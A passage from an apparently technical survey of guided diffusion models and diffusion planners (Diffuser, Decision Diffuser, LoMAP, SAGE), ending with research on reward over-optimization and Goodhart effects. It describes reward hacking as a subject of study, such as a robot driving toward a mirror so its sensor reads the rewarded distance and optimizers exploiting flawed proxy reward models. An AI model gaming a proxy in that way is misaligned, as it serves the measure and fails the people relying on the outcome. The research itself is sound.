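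At high noise levels the two groups overlap, so the guidance term pushes samples to the right. With a large γ, the push carries them past the 2-metre edge, and later steps bring them back only to the edge. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for two such classes and a deterministic sampler with exact scores, nearly all samples land close to the outer edge once γ is large. Their bound on the distance from that edge shrinks very slowly, by only 29% when γ rises from about 100 to about 10,000.

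Normal distributions extend indefinitely, and for two normal clusters with means of −1 and 1 and variances of 1, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the distance samples move outward grows at least as fast as the square root of γ − 1 when γ is large. At γ = 10, a numerical solution of the sampler's equation puts the median sample at about 3.5, whereas the tilted distribution peaks at about 1.6.

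Errors in the learned scores can push samples completely outside the region the data occupy. For any error above zero, Chidambaram and colleagues construct two classes and slightly wrong scores for which a large enough γ sends nearly every sample out of both classes. Training data are scarce outside that region, so a network can be badly wrong there and still have a tiny average error. More accurate training barely helps in this construction, since cutting the average squared error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the theorem's threshold for γ − 1 by only about 12%. The theorem proves that such errors are possible but doesn't show that trained networks make them.

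Bradley and Nakkiran describe a case where guidance avoids network errors instead. They trained a small network on a distribution with one dominant cluster and several minor ones. The network learned the scores accurately only near the dominant cluster, and at γ = 3 the samples concentrated there. Avoiding network errors in this way may be one reason guidance improves images. For a planner, a higher γ could make infeasible plans more or less common, depending on where the network is accurate.

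A large image model also shows evidence of outward movement. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 100 prompts. As γ rose, the arrays that the model decodes into images grew in magnitude and the colours became more saturated. To explain this, they prove for mixtures of normal distributions that guidance moves samples from an outlying class further out. Their remedy limits the arrays' growth by rotating the conditional prediction further from the unconditional one instead of extrapolating along a line. In their tests, this kept colours natural at high guidance scales and improved how well the images matched the prompts.

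### Higher classifier probability, on average

Guidance can still enforce the condition even when it misses the tilted distribution. Li and Jiao (2025) prove in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* that stochastic guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c | x) over the generated samples. Unlike Chidambaram and colleagues' theorems, this result isn't limited to a few simple distributions.

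The proof starts from the unguided conditional sampler, which keeps the average of 1/p(c | x) constant across denoising steps. Guidance adds a push in the direction that lowers 1/p(c | x) fastest, so the average falls.

The reciprocal gives great weight to the worst samples, so the theorem doesn't rule out guidance that improves the average reciprocal but lowers the average probability of meeting the condition. Suppose that guidance raises one sample's probability from 1% to 10% and lowers nine others from 90% to 60%. The average reciprocal improves from 11.0 to 2.5, but the average probability falls from 81% to 55%.

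Li and Jiao tested this on ImageNet, using a separate classifier and 20,000 samples from a pretrained model. Stronger guidance improved the average reciprocal of the classifier probability, but at every tested scale below γ = 11, some samples had a lower classifier probability than they would have had without guidance. The theorem also doesn't cover variety among samples. In the table example, every right-hand drive already has a probability of 1, so a sampler could produce the same drive every time without making the average worse.

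### Mode collapse

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* by Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studies mode collapse, or loss of variety. Most earlier theory treats the unconditional distribution as a mixture of all the classes, which makes it more complicated than the conditional one. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that the reverse is true of real networks, because their unconditional samples are much cruder. They therefore model the unconditional distribution as a single normal distribution and the conditional one as several clusters at equal distances from the normal distribution's centre. They derive an exact formula for what a deterministic guided sampler produces under this model.

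In this formula, guidance moves each cluster γ times as far from the centre, which exaggerates its distinctive features. It also concentrates samples around the sample produced from a starting array of zeros, though this concentration provably has a limit.

Under this formula, guidance can make a rare kind of plan much rarer. Suppose 90% of the plans that meet a condition belong to one cluster and 10% to another, far apart on a line. The rare cluster's share falls to 1.3% at γ = 3 and to 0.2% at γ = 5. The magnified clusters would keep their original shares only if the starting noise had a variance of γ. The sampler starts with a variance of 1, so too few starting points lie far enough out to reach the rare cluster.

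The tilted distribution would give the rare cluster an even smaller share, 0.14% at γ = 3, because it raises each cluster's share to the power γ before rescaling. Guided samples are therefore not always more concentrated than the tilted distribution, although they were in Bradley and Nakkiran's example.

Pfrommer and colleagues also looked for the two effects in large pretrained image models that take class labels or text prompts. They found magnified features and a limited concentration around the image generated from zero noise, in the directions that the formula predicts.

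## Planning with guided diffusion models

A guided diffusion planner samples in the same way as a guided image generator, but it generates a plan instead of an image and uses a predicted return instead of a class to guide sampling. Errors matter more in planning because a robot has to carry out the plan, which it can't do if the plan goes through a table. An error such as oversaturated colours still leaves a usable image.

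### One control step in Diffuser

Diffuser, the planner that Janner and colleagues introduced, consists of two networks. A diffusion model learns from all the recorded trajectories, good and bad, without seeing any rewards. A second network learns to predict the return of a trajectory from a noisy copy of it. To choose one action, the program:

1. observes the current state s and fills an array with random noise, one column for each time step of the plan,
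2. uses the diffusion model to compute the mean μ and variance Σ of the next, slightly less noisy array,
3. computes g, the gradient of the predicted return at μ,
4. draws the next array from a normal distribution with mean μ + αΣg and variance Σ, where α is the guidance scale,
5. overwrites the state in the first column with s,
6. repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains,
7. carries out the first action of the finished plan.

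The robot then observes its new state and replans. Steps 2 to 4 are classifier guidance, with the return in place of the classifier's log-probability. If the guidance were exact at every noise level and α = 1, the plans would follow the exponential tilt with λ = 1.

Step 5 makes every plan start where the robot is, and the diffusion model adjusts the neighbouring columns to fit. Its convolution layers use only nearby time steps, so a single denoising step can make the plan consistent only over short stretches. Over many denoising steps, these corrections spread along the array until the whole plan fits together. Because the layers work locally, Diffuser can also stitch together pieces of different recordings. The network can handle arrays of any width for the same reason, so the user can change the length of the plan after training.

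The main practical drawback is slowness, because every action requires a full run of denoising. Janner and colleagues shortened the run by adding some noise to the previous plan and denoising from there, instead of starting from pure noise. On a simulated walking robot, this worked almost as well with a tenth of the usual denoising steps.

### Writing the goal into the plan

Diffuser doesn't need a return predictor when the objective is to reach a particular state rather than maximize a quantity. It writes the goal state into the last column, just as it writes the current state into the first, and restores both after every denoising step. The diffusion model fills in the columns between them. This is called inpainting, after the image-editing technique that fills a missing region of a photograph to match its surroundings.

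For the robot in the room, the factor h is then zero for every plan that doesn't end at the door. This requires no guidance scale, and the finished plan always ends at the door. But if the door is too far away to reach in the number of columns in the array, the plan must contain a jump that the robot can't make.

Janner and colleagues tested inpainting with Diffuser in Maze2D, where a point must travel through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score, Diffuser averaged 119.5 and IQL, the best value-based method in the comparison, averaged 47.0. They then moved the goal to a random place in every episode. Diffuser needed no retraining and averaged 129.4, while a version of IQL adapted to changing goals averaged 16.9.

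In a second test, a robot arm had to stack blocks after training on 10,000 demonstrations. One diffusion model handled three tasks, each scored so that 100 means perfect execution. It scored 58.7 for building a tower in any order, without guidance. It scored 45.6 for a tower in a specified order and 58.9 for rearranging blocks to match a given layout. Guidance for these two tasks used one factor for the final arrangement and another that kept the gripper in contact with the block. CQL scored 24.4 on the first task and zero on the others.

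### Why Diffuser avoids an ordinary optimizer

Strong optimizers exploit errors in learned dynamics models, producing plans that resemble adversarial examples. Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser to address this problem. Other researchers had dealt with it by using weak optimizers, such as random shooting, or by relying on value functions instead of planning. Diffuser makes planning almost the same as sampling, so every step of the search uses the model that predicts what is realistic.

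An experiment on the simulated walking and running robots supports this design. Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as the dynamics model for MPPI, a conventional optimizer that samples many action sequences. The combination did no better than random actions, so Diffuser's success doesn't seem to come from predicting the dynamics more accurately.

Conventional planners can perform poorly even without model errors. MPPI averaged only 16.2 in Maze2D when planning with the true dynamics. Searching by sampling action sequences works poorly when the only reward is hundreds of steps away.

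Diffuser's results were less impressive with return gradients than with inpainting. With return gradients, it averaged 77.5 on the nine D4RL datasets from walking and running robots, compared with 77.6 for CQL, 78.9 for the Trajectory Transformer and 74.7 for Decision Transformer. Its standout results, on mazes, used inpainting without a return gradient.

### Decision Diffuser

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* changes both how the planner generates actions and how the user sets the objective. Its planner, Decision Diffuser, generates only states. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the action that leads from each state to the next. According to the paper, action sequences are harder for a diffusion model to generate because actions may be discrete or, like the torques in a robot's joints, change abruptly, while states usually change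 smoothly.

The objective is applied through classifier-free guidance, using each trajectory's return, scaled between 0 and 1, as the label. At run time the user sets this label to 1, the highest return. The sampler also adds less fresh noise than usual at each step (low-temperature sampling) to favour the most typical plans for that return. The program writes the last few observed states into the start of the plan, generates the rest, and uses the inverse dynamics model to find the next action.

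Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser in the same comparison. On two datasets from Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm must complete several kitchen tasks in a row, Decision Diffuser averaged 61 and CQL averaged 51.2.

The paper also tested the two changes separately on the one-legged hopping robot. Averaged over three datasets, Diffuser scored 87.6. Switching to classifier-free guidance while still generating actions lowered the score to 84.7, and inferring the actions with an inverse dynamics model instead raised it to 97.0. The improvement on this robot therefore came from the inverse dynamics model, not from classifier-free guidance. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports that Decision Diffuser's performance falls to Diffuser's level as the environment becomes more random.

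Lu and colleagues later confirmed the benefit of separating states from actions. In their study of more than 6,000 models, generating only states worked about as well as generating states and actions together in Maze2D, but much better in Kitchen and AntMaze, where the robot's body is harder to control. Neither classifier guidance nor classifier-free guidance was clearly better. One possible reason is that the return still available changes as a task progresses, while a classifier-free planner keeps the same target throughout. Decision Transformer avoids this problem by subtracting each reward from its target.

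Decision Diffuser's main results all come from requesting the maximum return. They show that the model can find good behaviour in the data, but not whether requesting a normalized return of 0.5 would produce a mediocre one.

### Plans that go through walls

A return predictor learns from recorded trajectories, so its predictions for impossible ones are guesses. If it rates the straight line through the table at −3, its gradient pulls plans towards that line. The diffusion model pulls them back towards realistic crossings, but a strong enough guidance term can outweigh this. The finished plan then has a predicted return that the robot cannot achieve. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this drift away from the data among the main limitations of guided planners, along with poor sample selection and heavy computation. Replanning at every step helps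 only partly, since the robot still executes the first action of a plan that may be impossible.

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, found a problem that remains even when the return predictor trains perfectly. For a partly denoised array x, sampling from the exponential tilt requires the gradient of

log E[exp(R(τ)) | x]

where the average covers all the clean plans τ that x might still become. Diffuser trains its predictor with squared error, which yields E[R(τ) | x], the ordinary average return.

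Suppose x will become a five-second crossing on the right with probability p, and otherwise a seven-second crossing on the left. The ordinary average is −5p − 7(1 − p), so its slope with respect to p is always 2. The slope of the correct expression is 6.0 when p is 1%, 1.5 when p is 50% and 0.9 when p is 99%. Diffuser's guidance is therefore three times too weak when the faster route is very unlikely (p = 1%), and more than twice too strong when that route is almost certain (p = 99%).

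Lee and Choi prove that the error in the gradient can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of entries in the array. At that rate, making a plan four times as long doubles the error. The theorem guarantees an error this large only for some noisy plan, not for typical ones. Still, an inaccurate gradient can move a plan to where the diffusion model saw little training data, and the model may then fail to correct it.

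### Projecting plans back towards the data

Lee and Choi's remedy, LoMAP, needs no extra training. After each guided denoising step, the program:

1. estimates the clean plan that the current array is heading for,
2. finds the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate,
3. adds noise to them until they match the current noise level,
4. uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that explain 99% of the variation among them,
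5. removes every part of the array that lies outside those directions.

In the room, a plan that drifts from the right-hand route towards the table would lose any distortion that appears in none of the similar right-hand drives. This doesn't guarantee a feasible plan, because if the similar recordings include drives on both sides of the table, a mixture of the two still lies within the permitted directions and may run through the table.

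Lee and Choi measured infeasibility by giving planners random pairs of start and goal positions in Maze2D and checking the plans against the maze's true layout. A pair counted as a failure if any sampled plan crossed a wall. LoMAP failed less often than Diffuser on both mazes tested, and less often than Restoration Gap Guidance (RGG), an earlier method that trains a network to detect infeasible plans and steers away from them. RGG's plans also covered a narrower set of routes than LoMAP's.

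This test may have little to do with the error in the return gradient. Diffuser normally plans through these mazes by inpainting the start and goal, so its plans can cross walls even without a return gradient. LoMAP's projection can correct a plan regardless of what made it infeasible, so its success in the mazes doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation.

Fewer impossible plans went along with higher returns. Adding LoMAP to Diffuser raised its average in Maze2D from 119.5 to 136.3, with the largest gain in the largest maze, from 123.0 to 151.9. The average also rose from 77.5 to 82.8 on the locomotion datasets and from 13.3 to 34.2 in AntMaze, though the AntMaze result is still poor.

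LoMAP worked much better in AntMaze with Hierarchical Diffuser, a planner that first generates a series of subgoals and then plans the short stretches between them. Some of its subgoals led through walls, which no short-range plan could fix. Lee and Choi report an increase from 55.3 to 86.7, but their baseline was weak. On the dataset with varied goals in the large maze, they give Hierarchical Diffuser 46.0 without LoMAP and 82.0 with it, while Lu and colleagues list it at 83.6 without LoMAP. The improvement holds up better on the corresponding medium maze, with 98.0 with LoMAP against a listed 88.7 without it.

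### A separate test of feasibility

Diffusion Veteran, the planner from the 6,000-model study, uses best-of-N selection instead of guidance, with a critic scoring the candidate plans. This avoids distortion from a return gradient, but Diffusion Veteran can still select an impossible plan if the critic's score for that plan is too high.

In *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026; not the Lu of the Diffusion Veteran study) argue that a single critic cannot judge both value and feasibility well. A critic has to extrapolate to find plans better than those in the data, whereas a feasibility test should treat anything unfamiliar as suspect. Their method, SAGE, leaves the critic unchanged and adds a second test for feasibility.

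SAGE trains two networks on the recorded data, without rewards. The first learns to summarize states so that later states are predictable from earlier ones. The second predicts the next summary from the current summary and the action. Training penalizes the second network if its predictions stay accurate when the actions are replaced with wrong ones, so it cannot ignore the actions.

At run time, SAGE compares these predictions with the states in each candidate plan. Let z₀, z₁, … be the summaries of the planned states, a₀, a₁, … the actions and f the second network. The plan's energy is its average prediction error over the first K transitions:

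E = (1/K) Σ ‖f(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁

If the generator produces only states, an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. A plan that moves the robot from one side of the table to the other in a single step gets a high energy, because no recorded action has that effect. The program discards the 20% of plans with the highest energy, then picks the remaining plan with the highest J − 0.1E, where J is the critic's estimate and E is the energy. All the main experiments test a stretch of length K = 10. A much longer stretch makes the test less reliable because prediction errors accumulate, and too large a penalty favours easily predicted plans over good ones.

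To check whether the energy detects impossible transitions, the researchers shuffled the actions within a short window of real trajectories and measured how often a shuffled step had a higher energy than an untouched one. Guessing would give 50%. The energy was higher for the shuffled step 94% of the time in AntMaze and 98% or 99% in the other three groups of tasks, while ordinary dynamics models averaged 88%. However, shuffled actions are an artificial kind of error, and a planner's own mistakes may be harder to detect. In a separate maze test with 500 candidates, using the critic alone could select plans that crossed walls or left the maze, and SAGE suppressed these.

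SAGE improved the average return of Diffusion Veteran from 81.8 to 85.6 in Kitchen, from 81.6 to 84.5 in AntMaze and from 82.9 to 84.4 in locomotion, but took 6.8% more computing time per decision. The increase in Maze2D, from 161.6 to 163.1, was not statistically significant. These comparisons use the researchers' own reruns of Diffusion Veteran, which scored slightly below its published results. Compared with the published averages, the gain is only 1.8 points in Kitchen and 1.3 in AntMaze, and disappears in Maze2D. A separate feasibility test seems useful, but the critic apparently did not choose impossible plans often enough to ruin performance on these benchmarks.

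Planners can also account for feasibility during sampling. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) supplements the return gradient with a second guidance term at every denoising step. This term uses a learned model of the environment's transitions to steer the plan towards consistency with the dynamics. The approach can therefore correct a plan as it is generated, whereas SAGE can only choose among finished plans. But it depends on an additional learned model, which may have errors of its own.

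### Planners and policies in 2025 and 2026

The main alternative to a diffusion planner is a diffusion policy, which uses the same kind of generator to produce only the next action. Diffusion-QL (DQL), a widely used diffusion policy, learns from a critic to favour actions with high estimated returns, but it does not plan a sequence of actions.

An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, combine the two. Their planner proposes the next state g, and an inverse dynamics model gives a distribution p_I(a | s, g) over actions that could lead there from s. When several actions would do, this distribution favours the ones most common in the data. An and Zhou replace that preference with the policy's:

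p*(a | s, g) ∝ p_I(a | s, g) · p_Q(a | s) / p_B(a | s)

p_B is how often action a occurs in state s in the recorded data, and p_Q is the probability that the critic-trained policy assigns to that action. An action gains weight when p_Q exceeds p_B, but it must still be a plausible way to reach g. One version of DPDP combines the networks during sampling, and the other trains a single network to imitate the combination.

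The table shows average scores. For DPDP it gives the better of the two versions, and for DQL the results of a later replication.

| Tasks | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser | Diffusion Veteran | SAGE | DPDP | DQL (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 77.5 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 89.1 |
| Kitchen | 54.1 | 61 | 83.8 | 85.6 | n/a | 60.3 |
| AntMaze | 13.3 | 3.0 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
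| Maze2D | 119.5 | n/a | 163.6 | 163.1 | 168.9 | 159.8 |

Diffuser and Decision Diffuser performed very poorly in AntMaze. Hierarchical Diffuser was the first to improve on them greatly, at least by the scores that Lu and colleagues list for two of the four datasets. Diffusion Veteran then averaged about the same score across all four. It drops guidance, generates only states, uses a transformer, and plans in jumps of several time steps, which let it look further ahead with the same number of planned states. Gains since then have been small. Independent reruns of Diffusion Veteran differ from its published averages by about two to four points in the mazes, which is as much as separates the newest methods. About three quarters of DPDP's improvement over its base planner in AntMaze came from one of the four datasets.

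Planners still perform worse than a good policy in locomotion. Lu and colleagues explain that a running robot gets a reward at every step for moving fast, so it gains little from looking ahead. Mazes and kitchen tasks reward the robot only for reaching specific goals, which favours planning. The planners' advantage over DQL is large in Kitchen but only a few points in AntMaze. All these results come from simulations.

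### A new reward for the same generator

Diffuser trains its diffusion model without rewards, so a user can change the planner's objective by replacing the return predictor. If the new objective is a simple differentiable formula, such as distance from a rug, the planner can use its gradient directly. A learned predictor must be trained on trajectories labelled with the new reward, but the diffusion model stays the same. Decision Diffuser, like Decision Transformer, needs retraining for a different reward.

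The evidence for this flexibility is stronger for goals than for rewards. The moving goals in Maze2D and the block tasks show that one diffusion model can plan for different destinations and arrangements. Janner and colleagues give an example of the planner producing suitable paths for a reward function not used in training, but they report no success rate.

*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) studies how a pretrained planner can use a new reward function, supplied at run time, for tasks unlike those in its training data. The paper notes that ordinary gradient guidance works best when the reward is smooth and has a single peak. Suppose a robot gets a small reward for reaching a window and a large one for reaching a door. A plan that starts to form near the window may follow the gradient there and never find the door. If the reward is instead 1 for picking up a key and 0 otherwise, the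 gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. The paper replaces plain gradient following with a tree-guided search for high-reward trajectories and still uses the pretrained model to keep them realistic.

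## Guidance strength and over-optimization

The guidance scale in a diffusion planner sets how strongly the objective influences sampling, as λ does in a tilt and N does in best-of-N. The objective may have little or no effect on the plans at low settings, while high settings may produce plans that have an excellent predicted return but are useless, a problem known as reward hacking or over-optimization. Two kinds of failure cause this problem, and they need different remedies.

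A sampling failure occurs when the reward is right but the sampler does not draw from the tilted distribution, as happens with classifier-free guidance. If the sampler does draw from that distribution but the reward is only a proxy for what the user wants, the result can be a reward failure. Suppose the robot's reward is highest when it passes the table's corner at 1.6 metres. If it usually swings out further than that, this is a sampling failure. If it drives towards a mirror that makes its distance sensor read 1.6 metres, this is a reward failure, and better sampling would make the robot drive to the mirror more reliably. Reward failures are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

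### One sample in place of an average

Exact guidance follows the gradient of log E[exp(λR(τ)) | x], as in Lee and Choi's analysis of Diffuser. The average is over every fully denoised result τ that the partly denoised array x could produce, and it rarely has a usable formula. A common substitute is to sample k possible results, average exp(λR) over them, and follow the gradient of the logarithm of that average. Each sample takes extra computation, so k is often one or a few. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) proved in *Are we really tilting?* that this approximation alone causes over-optimization, even when the data are normally distributed and the reward is correct.

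With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves the gradient of λR for a single ending. Random differences between draws average out over many small denoising steps, but a bias remains. In the exact expression, endings with a high reward carry the most weight. If the reward has a rounded peak, these endings lie near the top, where the gradient is small. The one-sample version gives all endings equal weight, including those far from the peak with steep gradients, so it pushes too hard. (For smooth rewards, Diffuser's return predictor has the same bias.)

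Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the exact effect for a normal distribution with mean μ and the reward −(x − a)², which peaks at a. Let σ be the variance, not the standard deviation, along one direction:

| | Exact tilt | One sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance from μ to a that the mean moves | 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ) | √(πλσ) · e^(−λσ) · erfi(√(λσ)) |
| Share of the variance that remains | 1/(1 + 2λσ) | e^(−2λσ) |

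Here erfi is the imaginary error function, and erfi(1) is about 1.65. At λσ = 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to the peak and leaves a third of the variance. One-sample guidance moves the mean 1.77 × 0.37 × 1.65, or about 1.08 times the distance, which is past the peak, and leaves only 0.14 of the variance. Other strengths give:

| λσ | Mean, exact tilt | Mean, one sample | Variance, exact tilt | Variance, one sample |
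|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

The shortcut does little harm at low strengths. At high strengths, it destroys nearly all the variety.

Human drivers passed the table's corner at 1.0 metre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres (a variance of 0.04). The reward peaks at 1.6 metres. With λ = 25, λ times the variance is 1. Under the exact tilt, the robot would pass at 1.4 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12 metres. With one-sample guidance, it passes at 1.65 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07 metres. The one-sample drives have a higher average reward, −0.008 against −0.053, so a user who watches only the reward would mistake the error for an improvement.

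Drawing more endings improves the result very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi proved that the distance between the results with k samples and with one sample grows at most in proportion to √(log k). Doubling this limit on the correction requires raising k to the fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096. Lowering λ is not a full solution, because no single value corrects both the mean and the variance. In the example, cutting λσ to 0.55 gives the right variance, but the mean still moves 77% of the way to the peak instead of 67%.

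### Damping the guidance

For a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, one-sample guidance is too strong by a factor that depends only on λ and the variance of the remaining possible endings. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore divide λ by that factor at every step. Let t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean output:

λₜ = λ/(1 + 2λvₜ), where vₜ = σ(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²σ)

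Here vₜ is the variance of the possible endings at time t. With λ = 1 and σ = 1, guidance starts at a third of full strength, rises to half midway, and reaches full strength at the end. In this simple case, the schedule makes one-sample guidance exact without extra computation. Real data have no single σ, so the user tunes it. Setting σ = 0 turns the damping off.

Tests of damping on FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, used three kinds of reward. The first measured how blue the image was. In a picture of a fox, ordinary one-sample guidance washed the orange out of the fur, while damped guidance turned only the sweater and background blue. The second favoured brightness inside a circle at the top right. Ordinary guidance brightened that area by removing a welder from the scene, while damping reached a high reward and kept the welder. The third, ImageReward, is a network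 trained to predict human preferences. Given a prompt for a split scene of a miner above and below ground, ordinary guidance produced a single dramatic scene, and damping restored the split. Across these tests, damping worked at least as well as drawing eight endings per step, with an eighth of the computation.

The evidence for damping on FLUX.1 is mainly example images, which don't show how often damping helps. These examples also combine the two failures. Blueness is a poor proxy for the quality of a fox picture, and any reduction in guidance might have preserved some of the orange fur.

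### Clusters that guidance cannot choose between

Damping controls how far samples move within one cluster of similar outputs, but a planner also has to choose between clusters, such as routes to the left and right of the table. Dandapanthula and Boffi studied two equally common clusters, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of −R. Under the exact tilt, an output falls in the better cluster with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which is 95% when λR = 3. Under guidance that uses any finite number of samples, including one, the probability is 50%.

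As with a reward for picking up a key, the gradient is zero at almost every sampled ending, so the sampler behaves as if it had no objective. The exact average, however, has a gradient, because moving x to the right makes right-hand endings more likely. A return predictor trained on noisy plans, like Diffuser's, can learn this smooth average, which avoids the problem.

Best-of-N also solves this problem, because it compares the rewards of finished outputs and needs no gradient. With N guided samples, the chance that at least one is on the better side is 1 − 2^(−N), or 97% for five samples. This chance does not depend on λ, so when λR = 1, best-of-5 still chooses the better side 97% of the time, although the tilted distribution gives that side a probability of only 73%.

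Even when the reward has a gradient, distant clusters remain hard to reach. The endings sampled from x usually belong to the same cluster as x, so even a very high reward elsewhere has little influence on the guidance. In a FLUX.1 test, the prompt described a desert diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and a second model set the reward by judging whether "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. Damping improved the reward slightly and best-of-N improved it substantially, which suggests that much of the outcome depends on the initial noise.

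### The rise and fall of true reward

Even a sampler that draws exactly from the tilted distribution can over-optimize an imperfect proxy. Suppose that an output's true reward equals its percentile in the proxy's ranking, as a fraction, except that the top 1% are exploits with a true reward of zero. The average true reward under best-of-N sampling is then N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1). It rises from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.81 at N = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.36 at N = 100, while the average proxy reward rises throughout.

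Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such curves for language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could compute the true reward at every stage. The true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and later declined, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of training data for the proxy but found no simple law for its effect.

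Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If selection moves the distribution by at most K nats from a base that ignores reward, an inequality for KL divergence limits the gain in average true reward:

gain ≤ K/b + bs²/2 for every b > 0

The right side is smallest at b = √(2K)/s, which gives gain ≤ s√(2K). The gain in true reward is therefore at most two standard deviations when K is two nats, and at most four when K is eight nats.

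The amount of preference data sets another limit. If the proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of outputs, it has information about at most 2M outputs. The highest of m independent normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 log m) on average. Let p be the chance that an output is relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ s√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

If every compared output were relevant (p = 1), 1,000 comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million comparisons at most 5.4. The recommended KL budget is close to log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks over-optimization. A thousandfold increase in data therefore raises the recommended budget by only about seven nats.

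The theory explains the rise and the ceiling but not the later fall. The best proxy in its proofs equals the average true reward given the data, so outputs are on average as good as predicted, and more optimization pressure does no harm. Trained proxies, however, overrate some outputs, and strong selection favors those outputs.

To test the data law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, selected among up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. Replacing best-of-N with an exponential tilt gave nearly the same result. A curve in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the preference labels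 were noisy. The data therefore support very slow growth more clearly than the exact square root. Each point on these curves also depends on choosing the best N, which the researchers could do only because they had the gold reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The √(2K) law depends on normally distributed rewards, for which extreme values are very rare. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

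Suppose that the proxy overrates an output by more than t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion under the base distribution. A system that produces such outputs once in every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base distribution, raises its average proxy reward by at least 1,000, with a KL divergence from the base of only about 0.02 nats. Users get almost no benefit, since 99.9% of the system's behaviour is unchanged. If the system produces outputs with larger errors less often, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.2.

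The exponential tilt is undefined in this example for every λ above zero, because the factor Z that makes its probabilities add up to one is infinite. A quantilizer avoids this problem by capping probability ratios, and with q = 0.01 its chance of choosing one of those outputs is at most one in ten billion per attempt. Bounding the proxy reward also removes the infinite tail, although a loose bound still allows large errors.

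### Choosing the strength

If the true reward rises and then falls, the best setting is at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for this peak with a method called HedgeTune. It requires a one-time set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, the latter perhaps from a slower, better judge. The program then:

1. replaces each proxy reward with its percentile among the sampled outputs,
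2. uses the true rewards to estimate how the average true reward changes with the setting,
3. finds the setting at which this rate of change is zero.

Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one at random with weights proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). Here the condition means that, at the right λ, proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs the system selects, so raising λ further brings no benefit.

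The method relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which seems too general. Suppose outputs in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9% are exploits and the top 1% are good again. Best-of-N then picks a good output 41% of the time at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25 and 99% at N = 500. That curve has two turning points, and a search for a point where the rate of change is zero could stop at the bottom of the dip. For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if true reward rises and then falls along the proxy's ranking. That pattern may be common, but it needs checking.

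The theorem also does not prove that reward hacking always occurs, although the paper calls it "inevitable". The possibilities it allows include a curve that rises steadily and one that falls from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy whose top scores they had deliberately corrupted. When only the top 5% were misleading, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 samples or more. They then trained small proxy models on the preferences of a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In runs where the true reward eventually fell, tuning λ found its peak. In runs where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

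### Quality and variety at the same reward

Image generators lose realism and variety when guidance is too strong, as seen in the rising FID of classifier-free guidance at high γ. Fine-tuning a generator against a reward can have a similar effect, although it changes the network's weights instead of its sampling steps.

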